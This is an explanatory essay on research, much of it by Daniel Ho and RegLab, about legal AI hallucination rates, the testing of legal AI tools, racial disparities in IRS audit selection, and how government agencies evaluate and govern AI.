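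Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, since it did not intend Ask Practical Law AI for research into case law. The objection was fair, and the tool's narrow library explains why it left so many questions unanswered. The company then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research. They ran the same questions on it in late May and in early June issued a revised paper that fully met the objection. AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

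Thomson Reuters then objected that the mix of questions was unlike what its customers asked, and said its own tests put the product's accuracy at about 90%. The researchers accept that they chose hard questions and that 33% is not an estimate of how often the tool errs in daily use. But they set out to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and a hard test is reasonable for that purpose. Trick questions don't explain the result either, since the products were most accurate on the false-premise questions. The revised study could not show how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer, because only the vendors know what lawyers really ask, and Thomson Reuters did not publish the data needed to work it out.

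The third objection is to the definition of hallucination. LexisNexis had promised only that its linked citations were real, and when it released a new version of its tool that spring it said its promise was "not perfection." By that standard, a real case cited for the wrong point is an ordinary error, not a hallucination. The researchers answer that a tool could then link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be hallucination-free. Their own definition is clear enough for others to apply. A fourth person, grading a sample of 48 answers from the written instructions alone, agreed with the original grade on 85% of them. But the headline rate doesn't show how often a product invents a case. The researchers also concede that an overruled case may be a useful place to start.

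Magesh and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. By then the vendors had moved on to newer products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for that reason, but also reports a newer failure. In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters assistant, apparently after August 2025. A single case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

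In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a legal research report that is the closest thing to a later independent comparison. ChatGPT and three smaller legal research products all scored higher overall than a group of lawyers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the report doesn't show whether their products have improved since 2024. On the available evidence, the advertising of 2023 and 2024 was wrong, but the current error rates of the two leading products are unknown.

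### Newer models and the growing number of cases

The evidence about chatbots is better. Liu and colleagues, including Ho's former co-author Henderson, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate was around 25% for the early models, fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

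The Princeton rate cannot be compared directly with those in the earlier studies, because it is a share of citations rather than questions and excludes real cases cited for the wrong point. Even a low rate per citation can leave many documents with a false one. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one false citation about 12% of the time at the lower rate and 49% of the time at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The study shows that a new model is not automatically more reliable than the last, but it ends with models from late 2025, so the rise in the error rate may not have lasted.

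Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested six language models, most of them recent and cheap, on a modified version of CaseHOLD, the multiple-choice test of holdings that Ho's group built. Demir removed the right holding from 1,670 questions and added the option "none of these," but the models still picked a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the lowest error rate, had scored 88% on the original test. That test always includes the right answer, so it could not show how often models choose a wrong holding when no right one is listed. Demir ran the models with little or no reasoning, and they might do better with stronger settings.

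The number of court cases involving hallucinated material has grown quickly. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Demir reports that by October 2026 one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. This gives some support to Magesh and colleagues' broad definition of hallucination, since the narrow one would exclude those errors.

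These counts don't show that AI is becoming less accurate, because they also rise when more people use AI, when judges look harder for false citations and when a tracker finds more decisions. Turning the counts into a rate requires knowing how many filings AI helped to write, which is hard to establish. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study that ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 1,600 random federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The detector flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the evidence for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal text, and that such tools wrongly flag the writing of many non-native English speakers.

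*Detection Objection*, a study from November 2026, strengthens that criticism. Over a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara, California, showed signs of AI drafting. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same filings depending on its settings. AI drafting is probably common, but a court should not punish anyone based on a detector's results. Using AI to write a complaint is also different from filing a false one, and a judge can check the citations without knowing whether AI wrote them.

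AI can help somewhat with that checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to a legal database. It caught 84% of the bad citations, but its F1 score was 55, which implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It caught only 53% of the wrong page references. Some failures occurred because GPT-5 lacked access to legal data, which commercial publishers control. People without lawyers face the same obstacle.

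### Who should do the testing

Magesh and colleagues point out that American lawyers have a professional duty to understand the tools they use and supervise the work. Without published error rates, a lawyer must either check every statement, which uses up much of the time saved, or take a risk of unknown size. They advise lawyers to confirm that the cited source supports each key point and treat an AI answer as the first step in research. But they think the products can already be more useful than keyword search.

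Ho has given judges a similar warning. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has suggested asking chatbots what a word ordinarily means when a case depends on it. Ho told The Verge in *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that it is a mistake to treat ChatGPT or Claude as "a lookup engine for American English," because that ignores how companies train and tune the models. A chatbot's reply may reflect those choices as much as common usage. Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow, have also reviewed how courts use AI and found it already in use for both administrative and judicial tasks.

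But individual caution doesn't produce public evidence. The vendors know what their customers ask, but they have an interest in the result. Large law firms can run their own tests, but when Paul Weiss tested a product called Harvey, it published no figures. University researchers are more independent, but they have to grade long answers by hand, and LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries. Once a test is published, a vendor can also correct its product's answers to those particular questions without fixing the underlying fault. In *There's No Free Benchmark* (2026), Guha and Ho treat legal benchmarks as an institutional problem and ask which institutions should build them. The history of *Hallucination-Free?* supports this approach, because a company could refuse to have its main product tested and relented only after bad publicity.

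Whoever builds the tests must also decide whose questions to include. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, criticize benchmarks, including LegalBench, for using facts and questions that a legal expert has already tidied up. People without lawyers leave out important facts, bury others in a long story and rely on folk beliefs about the law. In a small experiment, Lou and Shin rewrote law exam questions to sound like these people, and all three models did worse. About three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Dahl and colleagues had already warned that the people with the most to gain from legal chatbots also face the greatest risk, and a benchmark of well-formed questions can't show whether that risk is shrinking.

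Ho had made a similar argument in *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), written with Emily Black, Maneesh Agrawala and Fei-Fei Li. A system that does well on clear, posed photographs may do much worse on dim footage from a police camera, and two police departments may act differently on the same match. Ho and his co-authors proposed that vendors let buyers test a system on their own images, and that buyers make such a test a condition of purchase. They also wanted agencies to study how their staff respond to the system's suggestions, since an officer may trust a wrong match or ignore a correct one.

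## AI inside government agencies

Ho made an early case for AI expertise inside government in *Government by Algorithm* (2020), which he wrote with David Freeman Engstrom, Catherine Sharkey and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for the Administrative Conference. They surveyed 142 federal departments and agencies and found that 45% had used or experimented with AI. Agency staff had built more than half of the tools. They wanted agencies to build more in-house because staff know the agency's law and data better than a contractor does, and because an agency without experts can't judge what it buys.

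AI has since become routine in some agencies. The Department of Justice has listed 170 uses that support law enforcement, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has listed 166 in health and medicine, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

### Why courts miss systematic errors

Engstrom and Ho (2020) argued in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* that although people who think an agency has treated them unfairly can usually sue, their lawsuits will rarely expose a faulty algorithm. Their main example is a Social Security tool that picks out disability claims likely to succeed, so that the agency can grant them without a full hearing. Claimants who benefit have no reason to sue. If the tool wrongly passes over claimants who later win and receive back pay, a court may treat the delay as harmless. Claimants who lose will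 argue about their own medical evidence rather than the tool. The tool could therefore delay many valid claims without a judge examining it.

Courts are even less likely to review the software that agencies use to choose whom to investigate. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A company under investigation usually can't defend itself by pointing to a worse offender. Engstrom and Ho's interviews suggested that some officials had considered this protection from judicial review when choosing where to try AI.

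Their remedy is prospective benchmarking. When an agency adopts an AI tool, it sets aside a random sample of cases for staff to decide without the tool, then compares the results. Without random selection, other differences could explain the results. When Social Security compared offices that volunteered for new software with offices that refused it, any improvement could have come from more committed managers. An agency that keeps sampling can also notice when a tool gets worse because the cases have changed.

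Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses in the comparison. Staff used to a tool's warnings may look only for the errors it flags, and those who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the comparison cases. When staff and software disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is right, so experienced reviewers need to look more closely at some cases. Agencies also have little incentive to look for failures, so Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress or the president could require the comparison.

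Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus (2019) found that a quality review program at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals over veterans' benefits, had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5% of draft decisions and told judges about legal errors before the decisions went out. Ho and his colleagues compared reviewed decisions with the rest, using records of almost 600,000 cases. They blamed the program's design, because the board also used it to report an accuracy score, and catching more errors would have lowered the score. According to RegLab, a veterans benefits study led by Handan-Nader prompted a GAO inquiry and a congressional hearing. AI policies that rely on a human reviewer carry a similar risk, since the reviewer may have reasons not to find many errors.

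### How the IRS chose whom to audit

The group's best-known study of a government algorithm concerns tax audits. Outsiders could not measure racial differences directly because tax returns are confidential and the IRS doesn't record race. After President Biden ordered agencies in January 2021 to assess whether their programs were equitable, Treasury economists worked with RegLab and gave its researchers anonymized records, according to Stanford HAI (2023). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyzes about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 tax audits.

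They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, last name and neighborhood. Mortgage applications show how common a first name is in each racial group, and census data do the same for surnames and small areas. If the three clues are independent within each group, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplication:

odds of being Black = odds in the population × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighborhood ratio

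Each ratio measures how much more common that name or place is among Black people than among everyone else. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are roughly 0.14. For an imaginary taxpayer with ratios of 4, 2 and 5, multiplying the odds by all three raises them to about 5.6, which is a probability of 85%. The clues aren't independent, so the researchers checked the method against about 2.5 million North Carolina voters, most of whom had stated their race, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

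Elzayn and colleagues calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways that err in opposite directions. The first splits each taxpayer between the groups, so someone with an 85% estimated probability of being Black counts as 85% Black and 15% not. This understates the gap, because the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from zero to 100%. This overstates the gap, because among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audited those with a higher estimated probability, perhaps because they tended to be poorer. The voter records supported both patterns, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

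The two estimates of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and everyone else were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, in a year when the IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns. That made the audit rate for Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The researchers found similar gaps in other years from 2010 to 2018.

Much of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low- and middle-income workers that pays them any excess over the tax they owe. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. This difference accounts for 70% to 73% of the whole gap in the main analysis, and for 32% to 83% under other ways of dividing the gap. Software selects most of these returns without using data on race. The amount of underreported tax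 doesn't explain the difference, because the IRS audited Black claimants at higher rates at every level of underreporting.

To find the cause, the researchers used nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had randomly selected for research and checked almost line by line. They simulated auditing the same share of EITC claimants, 1.45%, with different targets. The rows marked "actual" show which claimants would be selected with perfect predictions. The audit rates come from the method that understates the gap.

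| What the selection looks for | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

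Using the model to find wrongly claimed credits nearly reproduced the IRS's pattern, but using it to find all underreported tax reversed the gap. People usually claim a credit wrongly because the child they list doesn't qualify. The child must be related to the taxpayer and live with them for more than half the year, so a person who helps raise an unmarried partner's child may not be able to claim the credit. Black claimants made errors about dependents on about 27% of returns, compared with 16% for other claimants. But the largest sums of underreported tax came from people who hid enough business income to appear poor enough for the credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black.

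The IRS keeps its real model secret, and the researchers could not publish its details, so the case against the target rests on simulation. The case is still strong because the simulated model used much the same data and, according to public documents, the main IRS program looked for credit errors. The target may not be the whole explanation, since the researchers suspect that the model also predicts less accurately for Black taxpayers. The IRS more often lacks data about them, especially about unmarried parents, according to TACRE (2024), the Treasury's advisory committee on racial equity.

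Changing the target to total underreporting would make tax audits of EITC returns almost ten times as expensive. The IRS spends about $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and $23 on any other EITC return, which it usually handles by mail. Each audit would find about $4,200 more, but a fixed budget would cover only about a tenth as many, and the IRS might find less money overall. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, describe the same conflict for income. Predicting how much someone underreported, instead of whether they did, shifted audits toward high earners and raised revenue. Judging audits narrowly by return on investment favored auditing poorer people, because those audits are cheap.

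There is also a policy argument for looking at credits, since about a quarter of EITC payments are improper and federal law requires agencies to measure such payments. But the law doesn't fix how many EITC claimants the IRS must audit, so the IRS largely chose this emphasis.

### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that he was deeply concerned by the findings. That September the IRS (2023) reported that its own research had broadly confirmed them. The agency promised far fewer mail audits of people claiming certain credits, changed how its software used information about where children live, and planned to pilot two other ways of selecting returns to audit.

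The Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA) found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the division handling most EITC audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. One of the pilots looks for business expenses on returns that claim credits, an idea taken from the Stanford study. But the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. Halving the number of EITC audits spares many people an audit, but it doesn't change the ratio between racial groups' audit rates if the same software picks the rest.

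GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) also found that when taxpayers don't answer its letters, the IRS usually counts the audit as a success, as if it had confirmed an error. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond, so using past results to plan audits could steer them toward people who don't respond. Some risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in January 2025.

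Job cuts have since made the effect of these reforms harder to judge. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Political Wire's *IRS Audit Revenue Has Plummeted Under Trump* (2026) reports that audit revenue also fell sharply. An agency losing examiners will find it hard to move from cheap letters to expensive reviews of business income.

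### Finding bias and correcting it

Most agencies do not have Treasury economists who can estimate race for them. In *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (2023), Arushi Gupta, Victor Wu, Helen Webley-Brown, Jennifer King and Ho examined why so many agencies had struggled to carry out Biden's order. Privacy law limits data collection, and other rules make it slow to add a question to a form or link records held by different agencies.

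The privacy objection to collecting more data is serious. Records of race can leak, and a later government can use them for another purpose. Estimating race from names avoids asking people for it, but creates a sensitive guess about someone who never agreed to it. In the tax study, Treasury economists worked in a separate, closed environment on the steps that required names, and the Stanford researchers received only anonymized results. This possible compromise protects individuals fairly well, but it depends on having staff who can do the work.

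Ho and Alice Xiang argued in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that an agency may not be legally free to directly correct a disparity it finds. Many technical remedies for bias adjust scores or cutoffs according to a person's group, and American courts could treat this as unlawful racial classification. Ho and Xiang thought that cases on government contracts offered a better defense than cases on university admissions. Courts had sometimes allowed a government to favor minority-owned firms when it had evidence of its own past discrimination and matched the remedy to that evidence. An agency could similarly measure how much it had contributed to a disparity and correct for that amount.

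This argument has since become harder to make. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. It still recognized remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, so part of Ho and Xiang's approach remains available, but a statistical gap alone is unlikely to justify such a remedy. In 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had led to the tax study and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies with unequal effects.

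People who favor a color-blind government object to adjusting results by race on principle, as well as for the legal risk. They think the state should treat citizens as individuals, and that officials who make such adjustments will entrench the racial categories they hope to make irrelevant. Changing what the IRS looks for partly meets this objection, since the new model would ignore race like the old one. Critics could still object if officials chose the new target to change the racial mix of audits, but the IRS would have a stronger answer if it chose the target to find more unpaid tax.

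Ho has also studied cases where ignoring group differences produces mistakes. In 2025, he built a benchmark of about 16,000 questions with Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and Sanmi Koyejo to test how well language models identify when groups should be treated differently. For example, a synagogue may lawfully require its rabbi to be Jewish, so a model that calls every religious preference illegal is wrong. The ten models tested often missed such distinctions, and common methods of reducing bias could make their performance worse. The benchmark doesn't settle when government should take race into account.

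### Searching deeds and statutes

RegLab's work for local governments has produced some of its clearest successes. A 2021 California law requires counties to find and redact racial covenants, clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a home. Courts stopped enforcing these covenants in 1948, but they remain in the records. Santa Clara County alone had more than 80 million pages to search, according to the Haas Center for Public Service's *Daniel E. Ho Receives Roland Prize for Public Service in Law and Policy* (2026).

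Faiz Surani, Mirac Suzgun, Ho and others adapted an open language model to find covenants and ran it on 5.2 million pages from the decades when covenants were most likely to appear. In tests, it found over 99% of the covenants with almost no false alarms. The computing cost about $260, less than 2% of their estimate for a comparable commercial model. They estimated that it saved 86,500 hours of reading, assuming someone would otherwise have spent about a minute on every page. County staff review what the model finds before they redact anything. The task suits AI unusually well because covenants use similar wording and a lawyer can confirm one at a glance.

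Policy sludge, meaning obsolete or needless legal requirements, can be hard to identify. RegLab's Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) searches a legal code for provisions of a given kind, such as every duty to write a report. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, began using it with RegLab to find old and redundant sections of the city's code. In July 2026, RegLab announced similar work with New York, California and Maryland. Some of New York's outdated rules mention faxes and telegrams.

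A lawyer can catch a provision that STARA wrongly flags by reading the text, but may never know about one it misses, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. Missing a requirement is tolerable in a cleanup, since the requirement stays in force, but it would matter more if a government relied on the search to learn all its legal duties. In San Francisco, the city attorney's office reviews the results, and the city's legislators must vote on any repeal. They also have to decide what counts as needless, because a report that officials find tedious may be useful to a journalist or an advocacy group.

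### How much procedure agencies should follow

Ho told a Senate committee in May 2023 that government can't govern AI without understanding it, and urged Congress to help agencies hire people with technical skills. The White House budget office was then preparing rules for agencies' own use of AI. The final rules, issued in March 2024, required impact assessments, testing and monitoring for systems that affect people's rights or safety. In April 2024 Ho, Cuéllar, Jennifer Pahlka and three others sent the federal government guidance on using AI responsibly. They warned that uniform procedures could stall harmless uses. If software that sorts mail needs the same paperwork as software that denies benefits, an agency with few experts may give up on the mail software and have less time to examine the benefits software.

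Civil rights advocates still have good reasons to want strict minimum practices. People who apply for benefits or face a tax audit can't choose another agency, and they rarely know that an algorithm was involved. The tax study strengthens this argument because the IRS program that selected most EITC audits dated from 2001 and did not use race, so officials could easily have considered it low-risk. The scale of the gap emerged only after a president ordered agencies to look for disparities. NYU Law's *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* called for immediate action and cited agencies' duty under federal policy at the time to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination.

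Ho and civil rights advocates disagree less than it first appears. Ho's random comparison of AI with human decisions would be a minimum practice if Congress required it. He and his co-authors object mainly to applying the same steps to every tool, while the advocates worry that agencies will avoid the requirements by calling a dangerous tool harmless. A short screening test for every system, with full evaluation for those that affect benefits, penalties or liberty, would address both concerns. Someone outside the program would need to check the screening, given how the veterans' board handled its own accuracy score.

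Federal rules have moved partly in this direction. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the 2024 rules with a shorter set for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test those systems before use and monitor them afterward, but they no longer face a separate requirement to assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination. In November 2026, RegLab and Stanford HAI published a blueprint for how agencies can evaluate AI tools in high-stakes public services. An agency that adopts it will still need staff to run the tests and a manager willing to drop a tool that fails.
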